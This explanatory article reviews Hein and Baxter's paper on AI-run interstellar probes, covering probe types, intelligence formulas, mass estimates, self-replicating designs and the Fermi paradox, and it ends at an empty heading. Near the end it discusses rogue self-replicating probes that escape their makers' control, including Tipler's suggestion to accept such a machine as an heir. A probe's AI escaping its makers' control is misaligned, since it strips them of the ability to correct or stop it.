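# Hein and Baxter on AI-run interstellar probes, and the Fermi paradox

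## The paper, its four types of probe and the Fermi paradox

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft meant to study another star and its planets at close range. Engineers have drawn up detailed designs since the 1970s, but nobody has built one. Any such probe would be hard to control from Earth. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is more than four light years away, so a probe there that radioed Earth for instructions would wait more than eight years for a reply. Present-day spacecraft can put themselves into a safe mode after a fault, and Mars rovers stop in front of unexpected obstacles, but they wait for instructions when they encounter something new. At Alpha Centauri, the software on board would have to decide what to do.

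Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, worked out what kinds of AI interstellar probes would need. Their most demanding cases call for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI that does a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. There is no agreed test for AGI, but one proposal, described in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), is to see whether a robot sent into an average American house can work out how to make coffee. Hein and Baxter treated AI and interstellar travel together because they put the median forecast for AGI around the middle of this century, roughly when they expected the first interstellar launch.

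A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination and sends them on to other stars, so whoever launches it pays only for the first probe. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of machines that reproduce.

Such probes matter to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the reasons to expect other technological civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. If a single civilization had released self-replicating probes long ago, their descendants might by now have reached many stars, including the Sun.

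The senders could be machine intelligences. Astronomers use ETI for extraterrestrial intelligence of any kind, and a post-biological ETI is one that runs on machines, whether it succeeded its living makers or they built it as something separate. It would be able to cross interstellar space more easily than living beings because it would have no body to keep alive.

### Where the paper came from

Andreas Hein is a space systems engineer, and Stephen Baxter is a prolific science fiction novelist. The preprint of their paper is dated 20 November 2018, and the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society published the paper the following year. Hein was executive director of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British institute, when Centauri Dreams' blog post on interstellar flight, *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), introduced the paper to a wider readership.

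The paper's engineering comes from an earlier preprint, Hein's *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), which has the same generic spacecraft and nearly the same table of masses. In the preprint, Hein sorted probes by the kind of AI on board: specialised software, an emulation of a human brain, an AGI designed from scratch, or a "hive mind" of many agents. He and Baxter instead sorted them by purpose. They combined this new scheme with a survey of the technical literature, a good deal of science fiction, some formal notation from AI theory and the 2016 design sketch. Novels supply much of the detail for some of the types. Hein and Baxter called their method explorative engineering, a term from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler.

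Hein and Baxter cite work on the Fermi paradox but do not discuss the paradox itself. They cite Frank Tipler's "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" (1980) for the idea that self-replication would make exploration cheap. Their examples of earlier proposals for advanced or self-copying probes include Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 paper on intergalactic spreading and a 2017 conference paper by M. Jones on von Neumann machines and the Fermi paradox. The word "Fermi" appears in the preprint only in the titles of cited works, and Hein and Baxter draw no conclusion about why no alien machine has turned up. The abstract of the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2019), adds the phrase "from an engineering perspective" but no argument about the paradox.

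### Explorer, Philosopher, Founder, Ambassador

The Explorer is the type most like existing spacecraft. It carries out a science programme fixed before launch, in a system that astronomers have already characterised from a distance, and it can make spare parts from stored designs. Hein and Baxter's example is Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's 1970s design for a probe that would fly past Barnard's Star and repair itself on the way. They suggest software that uses deep learning to recognise features and genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by variation and selection, to put tasks in order.

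A Philosopher does open-ended science. It notices things nobody predicted, forms hypotheses and tests them, within limits such as rules against contaminating other planets. AXIS, the probe in Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels* (1990), is an example. At Alpha Centauri it sees circular structures on a planet, supposes that an ETI made them, and later disproves this hypothesis. Hein and Baxter also imagine a Philosopher that sends home a simulated model of the system it has studied, or one whose software travels between probes as a radio signal, at the speed of light.

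Founders are probes that build things. The main example is the seedship, which carries frozen embryos, or only genetic data, and must build a habitat from local material and then raise the first generation of colonists without any adult humans. Hein had earlier co-written a proposal that androids running a well-programmed expert system could serve as parents. Hein and Baxter call this "perhaps" optimistic. They cite a palaeoanthropologist's prediction that infants cut off from all adults would develop pathologically and die out, and point out that a child also needs microbes that it may normally pick up from other people.

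The idea of the Ambassador comes from the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, who proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilization might send out many cheap probes with AI of at least human level instead of beaming signals. A probe that reached a star whose inhabitants used radio would announce itself, perhaps by repeating their transmissions back to them. Bracewell thought civilizations might be a thousand light years apart or more. Exchanging signals over that distance would take millennia, but a probe that had already arrived could converse at once. A durable probe could also wait for somebody to talk to. In a later book, Bracewell suggested that the probe should deal with one "competent worldwide entity", such as NASA, to avoid setting rival nations against each other. He also supposed that its computer need be no larger than a human head, whereas Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with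 a brain's computing power would weigh hundreds of tonnes in 2050. Hein and Baxter add that an Ambassador might have to hide the direction it came from, in case its hosts proved hostile.

Ellery (2023), in *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, instead distinguished flybys, exploration within the target system, and encounters with ETI. This scheme has no counterpart to the Founder.

Hein and Baxter set out what each type must be able to do in a table of eleven capabilities, which reduce to five groups:

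| Capability | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images and signal patterns | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Devising and testing hypotheses | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifying and processing resources | no | no | yes | no |
| Design, construction and testing | no | no | yes | no |
| Translation and conversation | no | no | no | yes |

This does not fit their text. They define the Philosopher as able to use local resources "to a limited extent", including to manufacture replicas, and they discuss self-replication mainly under that type. They also write that a Philosopher would design things as well as manufacture them. Yet in the table only the Founder can find or process raw material, or design or build anything. Perhaps these entries cover only work on the scale of a habitat. That could explain the Philosopher's blank entries if it built only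 a few sub-probes, but hardly if it copied itself whole, including its computer. The last row has a smaller slip, since it marks the Founder as unable to hold a conversation even though the Founder may have to bring up children.

Self-replication is the misplaced capability that matters for the Fermi paradox. Hein and Baxter think most missions don't need AGI, because narrow but highly capable AI could in principle do each task separately. The exception they name is the Founder. Whether a self-replicating probe has to wait for AGI therefore depends on whether self-replication belongs to the Founder or to another type. They assign it to both, since their discussion of the Founder also lists it among that type's construction works.

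### Ranking the types by a formula

Hein and Baxter also try to order the types by intelligence. For this they use a measure from Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. Its ancestor is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a definition meant to cover every kind of system without favouring particular senses, environments or goals. Goertzel wanted something nearer to people and working AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised, and so made the score relative to the goals and surroundings an agent is likely to meet. The result is "pragmatic general intelligence":

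Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and g is a goal. V, the expected goal achievement, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much reward the agent can expect from pursuing that goal in that environment over a given time. The weight ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the probability of the goal within it. The sum runs over every combination of environment and goal.

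Hein and Baxter illustrate it with two agents in a single environment. The generalist has an expected reward of 0.2 on each of two goals, and the specialist has 0.4 on one goal and nothing on the other. They give both agents a total of 0.4, but this leaves out the weights, which are the probabilities of the goals. If each goal has a probability of one half, both agents score 0.2 (0.1 + 0.1 for the generalist and 0.2 + 0 for the specialist). The intended tie remains, but only because the weights are equal. If the specialist's goal has a probability of 0.9, the specialist scores 0.36 and the generalist still scores 0.2. If that probability is 0.1, the specialist's score falls to 0.04.

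So the ranking of agents can depend entirely on the choice of weights. Hibbard (2008) had raised a related difficulty for Legg and Hutter's measure in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proving a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version of it. Such results show that no method beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. Hein and Baxter give no numerical weights for the stars their probes might visit, so nobody can calculate a score for any of the four types, and any ranking of them has to depend on other assumptions.

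Hein and Baxter assume that the Explorer's reward is close to zero in any environment sufficiently unlike the solar system, where it was trained. They then take a limit in which the likeness shrinks to nothing, so the score of zero follows from their own assumption. It is reasonable to expect the probe to do worse in less familiar environments. Alex Ellery, in a later review that Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports, also warned that deep learning needs large sets of training data, which will be scarce around other stars. But zero is too low a score for a probe that photographs a baffling planet and sends the pictures home. The Explorer also isn't supposed to go anywhere very strange, since by definition its target is a system with known properties.

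The step from Philosopher to Founder is weaker. Hein and Baxter reason that a Founder's expected goal achievement is equal or higher because it has more goals and must meet stricter standards, since people's lives depend on its habitats. These demands show how capable a Founder would have to be to succeed, but a harder job does not make a machine more capable, and for a machine of given ability, stricter standards lower the reward. Hein and Baxter are more careful elsewhere. They note that an Explorer with its own workshop need not outscore one without, since building a larger telescope aperture might shift the craft's centre of mass, use up fuel and shorten its life. They also concede that a Philosopher could do better than a Founder at particular goals, such as devising hypotheses. If those goals are weighted heavily enough, the Philosopher scores higher overall.

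The Ambassador is not part of this order. For an encounter between a probe and an ETI, Hein and Baxter instead use game theory to ask whether the two would cooperate or compete.

### What a Gödel machine guarantees

Hein and Baxter appeal to a theorem for only one comparison, the Philosopher's claimed advantage over the Explorer. They propose to run the Philosopher on a Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program that Schmidhuber (2003) set out in full in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its makers know or assume about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof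 that switching to the rewrite now would yield more utility than continuing the search. When a proof succeeds, the machine switches to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Hein and Baxter infer from this that a Gödel machine does at least as well as the Explorer for every goal in every environment, but the theorem does not support that. Utility is an expectation over the environments that the axioms allow, and a change can raise an average while making some cases worse. Suppose two kinds of planetary system are equally likely and the old program would earn a reward of 0.5 in either. A rewrite that earns 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other has an expected reward of 0.6, so the machine adopts it, but half the time it arrives at a system where the old program would have earned more.

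Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, making a proven switch is worth more to a Gödel machine than waiting for its searcher to find another one. The theorem does not compare the machine with other agents, such as the Explorer. Loading the Explorer's software as the starting program would bring the two closer, but the Gödel machine would still spend computing time on proofs that the Explorer never attempts, and it might find no proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove one. He argues that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

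Hein and Baxter add that such a probe could "even set its goals". It could rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite scores higher by its existing function, which gives it much less freedom than the phrase suggests. They also ask how to make sure that a machine able to change its own goals will not take harmful actions, but they leave the question open.

A weaker claim is defensible. Pragmatic general intelligence is an average, so a Gödel machine that began as an Explorer could match or beat the Explorer's overall score, provided that searching for proofs took few resources and the probabilities in its axioms agreed with those in the formula. The second condition is hard to meet for a Philosopher, because its makers would have to write down those probabilities before launch, for a planetary system that nobody has explored.

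## Engineering estimates of an AI probe and of a probe that copies itself

Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe built around 2050, with a computer as powerful as a human brain, would weigh about 260 tonnes. This figure covers only the part of the spacecraft that arrives at the star and excludes the engines and fuel for the journey. Nobody knows which route will lead to AGI, so they had to guess how much computing it would need. They assumed it would use as much energy as a simulation of a human brain.

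### Where the 260 tonnes come from

Hein and Baxter begin their calculation with the brain's computing speed, which they put at 10²⁰ flop/s. A flop, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Hein had credited the figure in 2016 to a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

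For the hardware they started from MareNostrum, a supercomputer in Barcelona that delivered 2.5 × 10¹⁰ flop/s per kilogram, and assumed a 100,000-fold gain by 2050:

10²⁰ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵) = 40,000 kg, or 40 tonnes

A human brain runs on about 25 watts. Hein and Baxter reckon that present or near-future hardware would need between 1 megawatt and 100 gigawatts for the same work, depending on how long current trends last, and they base the mass on 100 megawatts. Solar cells that yield 1 kilowatt per kilogram then weigh 100 tonnes. Radiators that shed heat at the same rate weigh another 100. They add 20 tonnes, half the mass of the computer, for everything else. (The 2016 version has the same entries but a total of 260,000 tonnes, evidently kilograms under the wrong heading.)

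Radiators weigh so much because a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. In a vacuum, a spacecraft must radiate the heat unless it ejects hot material, and radiating it takes a large surface facing empty space. Each watt of computing therefore adds mass in both solar cells and radiators.

The probe also has to stay near a star because it relies on solar cells. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) gives the intensity of sunlight as 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth and 50 near Jupiter. Collecting 100 megawatts of sunlight would therefore take about 0.07 square kilometres of solar cells at Earth's distance and 2 square kilometres at Jupiter's, before any losses in the cells. Hein and Baxter would place the main probe close to the star, behind a heat shield, to do the heavy computing while smaller probes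 explore.

Hein and Baxter switch the AI off between the stars, where there is no sunlight to power it. This fits poorly with their account of the voyage, during which the AI corrects the course, communicates with Earth and deals with faults. A small computer with its own power source could do the routine work, but the AI would not be running to deal with faults that needed real ingenuity. Switching it off may prevent some radiation damage, although cosmic rays can also destroy idle circuits.

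### How much the power assumption matters

Solar cells and radiators make up 200 of the 260 tonnes. If the same 40-tonne computer ran on 1 megawatt, the lowest power in Hein and Baxter's range, the total would fall to 62 tonnes. At 100 gigawatts, the highest power in the range, it would exceed 200,000 tonnes.

Hein and Baxter forecast that the probe's mass will fall from hundreds of tonnes in 2050 to dozens in 2060, based on continued growth in computing power per kilogram. The preprint gives the growth factor as "20.5", which is probably 2^0.5 a year with the superscript lost, or a doubling every two years. At that rate, the computer's mass would fall from 40 tonnes in 2050 to 1.25 tonnes in 2060, but a probe that still drew 100 megawatts would weigh more than 200 tonnes.

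The probe can reach a mass of dozens of tonnes only if computers also use less electricity per operation, which could well happen. Hein's 2016 preprint cites Koomey's law, the observed trend that computations per joule double every 1.57 years. Ten more years of this trend would cut the power requirement from 100 megawatts to about 1.2, and the mass of the cells and radiators to 2.4 tonnes. But Hein and Baxter do not apply the trend to the power entries in their table.

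### How fast is a brain?

The first number is a larger source of uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures range from about 10¹⁵ flop/s for a coarse model of a human brain to about 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules, so 10²⁰ is one point in a range of 28 orders of magnitude. The computation required varies widely even among the usual models of single neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond for one of the simplest models, and a few hundred to well over a thousand for one that tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane.

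Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked what computing speed would be enough to do the brain's tasks, which is a more useful question for a probe designer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computing needed to model neurons and the synapses that connect them. Another starts with the computing needed to imitate a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ flop/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ flop/s at under 10%.

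Later figures mostly fall between Carlsmith's estimate and Hein and Baxter's. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, so it adds no independent support. The highest recent values, up to 6.2 × 10¹⁸, come from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). In one of its two calculations, every neuron fires as fast as its recovery time allows, whereas most real neurons are silent at any given moment.

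The table below redoes Hein and Baxter's calculation for 2050 with these speeds. The last column assumes that power, and everything that depends on it, scales in proportion to the computer.

| Brain's speed | flop/s | Computer | Whole probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 kg | 2.6 kg |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 4 kg | 26 kg |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, highest value | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 tonnes | 16 tonnes |
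| Hein and Baxter | 10²⁰ | 40 tonnes | 260 tonnes |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 400 tonnes | 2,600 tonnes |

The 2.6 kg estimate in the top row includes no antenna or telescope and counts only arithmetic, so it is not a design for a working starprobe. Carlsmith warns that a computer must also store its data and move them fast enough, and that memory is often the tighter limit.

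A recent simulation supports this. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, used the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen to run a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. It ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ flop/s, only around 1% of the processors' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ flop/s. Neurons send tiny messages, averaging 357 bytes in this model, to destinations all over the machine, and supercomputers handle such traffic badly. The speed achieved would be an estimate of the brain's own speed only if the model kept pace with a living brain and its simplified neurons left out nothing important.

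The machine had so little memory that Feng and colleagues had it regenerate synapses by a fixed procedure as needed instead of storing them all. This would hardly work for a mind that had learned something, because its connections would depend on its history rather than a formula. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 288 gigabytes as the memory limit for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI processor, so holding one brain's worth of data in fast memory would take about 3,500 of them. In a probe that simulated a brain, the memory could weigh many times more than the arithmetic units. An AGI built on other principles might need much less of both.

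### Present hardware and present AI

Hardware already on the market has achieved part of the assumed 100,000-fold gain. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI processors announced in 2024, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. It performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ flop/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, roughly 5,000 times as much per kilogram as MareNostrum. Supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit numbers, which take more work, and at that precision the gain is only about 80-fold. To reach the assumed gain by 2050, hardware must improve by another factor of 20 if an AGI can run on 16-bit arithmetic, as neural networks do, or by a factor of more than 1,000 if it needs 64-bit arithmetic.

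The power assumption looks cautious by comparison. To reach 10²⁰ flop/s at 16 bits, these racks would draw about 67 megawatts, already less than the 100 megawatts Hein and Baxter allow for 2050, though they would weigh nearly 800 tonnes. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ flop/s would need 8 kilograms of the same hardware and less than a kilowatt.

Such racks are built for air-conditioned halls, and Hein and Baxter list radiation protection as a neglected problem. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a data-centre processor, an Nvidia H100, into Earth orbit on a small satellite and later ran language models on it. This is encouraging for computing in space, but Earth's magnetic field shields low orbits from much of the cosmic radiation that an interstellar probe would have to survive for decades.

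Hein and Baxter took their date for AGI, around the middle of the century, from surveys of forecasts, not from their hardware estimate. If Carlsmith is right, hardware fast enough to run an AGI already existed in 2020, when the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ flop/s. The remaining obstacles would then have been writing the software and training it, which takes far more computing than running it.

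Hein and Baxter asked for little more than image recognition and scheduling in the Explorer, which follows a set programme. AI has since been used for planning too. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars, each over 200 metres long, that an AI model had planned from images and terrain data. The model ran on Earth, and engineers checked its plans before sending them. An Explorer would have to run its planning model on board, without engineers to check the plans.

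The Philosopher must also choose its own questions. Hein and Baxter thought a prototype might keep a library of scientific hypotheses and produce new ones by recombining and mutating them. Language models can already propose hypotheses and write the code to test them without such a library. Reliability is harder to achieve, because a Philosopher would build on its own conclusions for years before anyone on Earth could correct a mistake. Ellery's 2023 review was about hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. A probe that carried the rules of chemistry and geology in this form would depend less on training examples, which don't exist for unvisited planets.

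All these figures describe human technology over a few decades, and an older civilization could have done far better. Hein compares them with the physical limits on computation in a 2016 preprint and finds that a probe running on one watt could in principle do the work of billions of brains. An alien probe could therefore weigh less than the 260 tonnes estimated here.

### How a machine can copy itself

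If a machine that builds things from instructions were given instructions for building itself, it would make a second machine that had no instructions and so could not build a third. Adding a description of the instructions doesn't help, because that description would need its own description, and so on.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the same instructions in two ways. One machine, A, copies them without interpreting them, as a photocopier copies a recipe. Another, B, follows them and builds what they describe, which is A and B. With I for the instructions, Hein and Baxter write the whole process as

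I + A + B → I + A + B

where the arrow means "creates". The new set is complete and can start again. The logician John Myhill later proved that a line of machines can even improve, each generation being able to prove more theorems than the one before.

The proof shows that a machine can copy itself in principle, but it assumes a supply of parts. Engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules, but a probe would have to start with rock and ice. Hein and Baxter think the main task for its AI would be adapting the design to the materials in local asteroids and moons. Sintering, which heats a powder until its grains fuse, works on many kinds of soil, while pure metals and alloys each need a special process. However, parts made by more general methods such as sintering may be weaker.

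*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) proposes a collection of different robots and probes that can replicate only together, rather than a single probe that copies itself.

### Three designs, from a 450-tonne factory to a suitcase

Robert Freitas designed a probe of this industrial kind in 1980. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes its payload as a 450-tonne robotic factory, carried by an enlarged Daedalus with an extra stage for slowing down at the target. Freitas allowed about 500 years for the factory to grow to full capacity after landing, after which it would build new starships. The factory has thirteen kinds of equipment, including mining excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots and "wardens" for repairs. Most of the starship's mass is fusion fuel, which has to come from the atmosphere of a giant planet.

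Freitas intended the system to make everything locally, including chips. Hein and Baxter object that he gave no details of the AI that would run it. Borgue and Hein object that there was no concrete system architecture to show that it could work.

Borgue and Hein instead asked what engineers could build with the technology of 2020. Their probe weighs under 100 kg, and its central section is about the size of a very large suitcase. A robotic arm scoops up asteroid material, a 5 kg printer forms parts from metal powder mixed with a binder, and the arm assembles them. The probe makes 47 kg of each copy, mostly structure and mechanical parts. The other 23 kg, including the computers, sensors, solar cells and wiring, has to come from Earth. A printer able to make electronics or solar cells would itself weigh over 100 kg and be very hard to copy.

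Even in theory, the economic case for copying is weak. Each copy needs 23 kg from Earth, while an ordinary probe without mining or printing equipment weighs 25 kg, so copying saves only 2 kg of launch mass per probe. Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at about 17 copies. The masses in their own table put it closer to two dozen, because the probe can make 47 of its 70 kg, which is 67% and not quite the 70% they quote. If that share rose to 75%, they expect copying would break even after seven copies.

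Borgue and Hein's probe runs on sunlight, and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to fuel a nuclear replacement, so it is not an interstellar probe either. They say the most prominent constraint is that AI is still immature, though they were judging the AI of 2020, and they leave part of the navigation to controllers on Earth. They don't say how long the probe would take to make a copy, and they acknowledge that they sacrificed detail on the replication process.

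Ellery is much more confident that a probe could make everything. Ellery has 3D-printed electric motors, and motors drive most of the machines in a factory, from drills to robot arms. Newer methods could also simplify Freitas's plant. Printing combines much of fabrication with assembly, and making parts only when needed removes the need for a warehouse. Ellery has also identified a way to print neural-network circuits for the electronics from a similar range of materials.

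"Imminent" is a strong word for this. A printed motor is a real component, but a working factory also has to extract the motor's materials from an asteroid and purify them. Identifying a method for printing circuits is an even earlier step, and those circuits would be far less dense than the processors assumed in the mass estimates above.

Probes can replicate indefinitely, and so fill the Galaxy, only if they make their own chips. Borgue and Hein's probe stops replicating when its stock of parts runs out, however fast it copies the rest. Lighter computers would make the stock last longer. At 0.4 kg each, the most favourable figure for 2050, a million computers weigh 400 tonnes, about as much as Freitas's factory. But they would supply only a million probes, and the Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. The first probe would have to carry at least 40 million tonnes of computers to supply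 one for each star.

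## Models of how far self-replicating probes would have spread

Suppose a distant civilization has learned to build probes that copy themselves completely, including their chips. The probes travel in hops of 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each hop takes 100 years. At every stop they take another 500 years to make copies, about as long as Freitas allowed for his factory to grow. The frontier therefore advances 10 light years every 600 years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the probes cross it in 10,000 hops, or 6 million years. The Galaxy is some 10 billion years old, long enough for more than 1,600 such crossings. Even if copying took 50,000 years at every stop, the probes would cross the Galaxy in only about 500 million years.

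The Hart-Tipler argument uses this arithmetic as evidence against other civilizations:

1. If other technological civilizations had arisen in the Galaxy, at least one would have launched ships or probes that go on spreading, and would have done so millions of years ago.
2. Such ships or probes reach every star in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.
3. They would still be in the solar system, and people would have noticed them.
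4. Nobody has found any.

Therefore no other technological civilization has arisen in the Galaxy.

### Hart's settlers and Tipler's machines

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He had settlers in mind, perhaps on voyages lasting several generations. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of light speed and slow down again with about nine times its own weight in fuel. At that speed settlers would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused at each colony for as long as a voyage. Other civilizations would therefore have arrived already unless they all started within the last 2 million years, after some 5,000 periods of that length in which none did. Hart thought this too great a coincidence.

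Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, credits Hart with self-replicating probes, but Hart's paper has none. The closest it comes is a ship with a robot crew and a cargo of frozen embryos. Frank Tipler introduced the probes in his 1980 paper, which appeared in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981). Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, wrote that Tipler had replaced Hart's humanoid colonizers with machines, which are sturdier and cheaper to maintain.

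Tipler's probe carries a machine of human-level intelligence that can build anything it has instructions for, including a copy of itself. A chemical rocket takes it to a nearby star at 0.03% of light speed, where it builds much faster probes that its makers could not afford. Tipler estimated that three initial probes, to allow for failures, would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The makers would pay nothing after that. Tipler calculated that the probes would explore the Galaxy in 4 million years if they travelled 5 light years at a time at a twentieth of light speed and spent 100 years making copies at each stop. They would take 300 million years if they used only the rockets of Tipler's time.

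Machines also make the first premise easier to satisfy. Hart's argument needs colonies that keep wanting to expand, but Tipler's probes would keep spreading even after their makers had died out, so a civilization would only need to decide to launch them once.

Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, estimates that probes would spread through the galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years, with each probe producing at most 48 offspring. This is consistent with every probe making two copies per generation, which would triple the population each time and produce 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, probes, enough for every star. But to cross 100,000 light years in 24 hops, the probes would have to travel more than 4,000 light years at a time. If they went from star to neighbouring star instead, distance would limit how fast they spread, because they could make enough copies long before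 they could deliver them.

### What their absence can establish

The first premise is the hardest to defend. Say that N civilizations arose early enough, and that each had a small probability p of launching unrestrained probes, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−Np)

The chance of an empty solar system is 37% if there are a thousand civilizations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching probes, or a million, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the number of civilizations, N, multiplied by each one's chance of launching, p, were above 3, the chance of an empty solar system would be below 5%, so the absence of probes is evidence that Np is small. But we cannot tell from absence alone whether the Galaxy has hardly any civilizations or a great many, nearly all of which choose not to launch probes.

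Tipler concluded that humanity is alone by effectively setting p to 1. About 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy are old enough to have produced a civilization whose probes could be here by now. No probes have come from any of them, so the chance that a star produces a civilization that sends probes must be 10⁻¹¹ or less. Tipler acknowledged that this limit applies to a combination of biological and sociological factors, but he argued that any species interested in interstellar communication would also want to send probes.

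Hart's defence was that an explanation based on choice must hold for every civilization at every time. The inhabitants of Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC but changed their minds by 599,000 BC, and civilizations around other stars might have chosen differently. This is a good reason not to set p very low for a long-lived civilization. A civilization with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking up expansion in any given millennium has a 63% chance of doing so within a million years.

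The formula also assumes that civilizations decide independently, so all N of them would have to choose restraint. A barrier in physics or engineering would stop all of them at once, and N could then be any number.

### Slow settlement and restraint

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, objected that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which colonization spreads, which is slower because a colony must grow before it can found others. In their example, Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and Americans explored the solar system, with centuries or millennia between steps.

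Newman and Sagan modelled settlement as diffusion, using equations that biologists use for the spread of animals. In their model, every planet has a maximum population, and emigration depends on how crowded the planet is. If populations grow to that maximum, settlers from the nearest civilization can have reached Earth only if their civilization has lasted more than 30 million years. With zero population growth, it would have to have lasted 13 billion years, which is longer than Hart's figure for the Galaxy's age. Newman and Sagan expected growth to be low because no expansion can keep up with exponential population growth. At 2% a year, humanity would fill every habitable planet within 160 light years in 500 years, even if the frontier moved at light speed.

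Other modellers disagreed. Newman and Sagan describe simulations by Jones in which the frontier rarely moved at less than a tenth of ship speed, so crossing the Galaxy would take about 10 million years. They rejected the result because it depended on unending exponential growth. But *Estimates of expansion time scales*, a paper from Los Alamos, concludes that only extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or ship range could slow or halt an expansion.

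This dispute matters less for probes than for settlers. A probe doesn't wait for a planet to become crowded, and its makers can program it to head for unvisited stars. Even 30 million years is only 0.3% of the Galaxy's age. A civilization may not last that long, but Tipler's probes can keep spreading after their makers are gone.

Sagan and Newman argued against Tipler in a 1983 paper. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their calculation that unchecked exponential copying could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years. They argued that any species clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger and refrain. The 2-million-year figure can't hold for the probes in the example above, which need 6 million years just to cross the Galaxy, but a slower catastrophe would still be a reason not to build them.

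Hart's reply applies here too, since one reckless civilization would be enough. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues later named the mistake of assuming that every civilization behaves alike the "monocultural fallacy". Kipping (2026) also uses the term in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* against explanations that need this assumption.

Tipler also argued that the danger was manageable. The makers could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest of the probe's programming that a copy without it would not work, or they could found colonies able to destroy any rogue probes. Failing that, they could accept a machine that escaped their control as an heir to their civilization. Ellery has proposed a copy counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. After a set number of copies, the probe's memory would degrade. Ellery also says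 such probes would need several layers of protection.

A reliable limit on the number of generations would remove much of the reason to abstain from building self-replicating probes, but it could also explain why none has arrived. With hops of 10 light years, a limit of 24 generations would keep every probe within 240 light years of home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes the expected form of replication as controlled, slow and hard to detect, which challenges the third premise instead of the first.

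### Predators, copying errors and gaps

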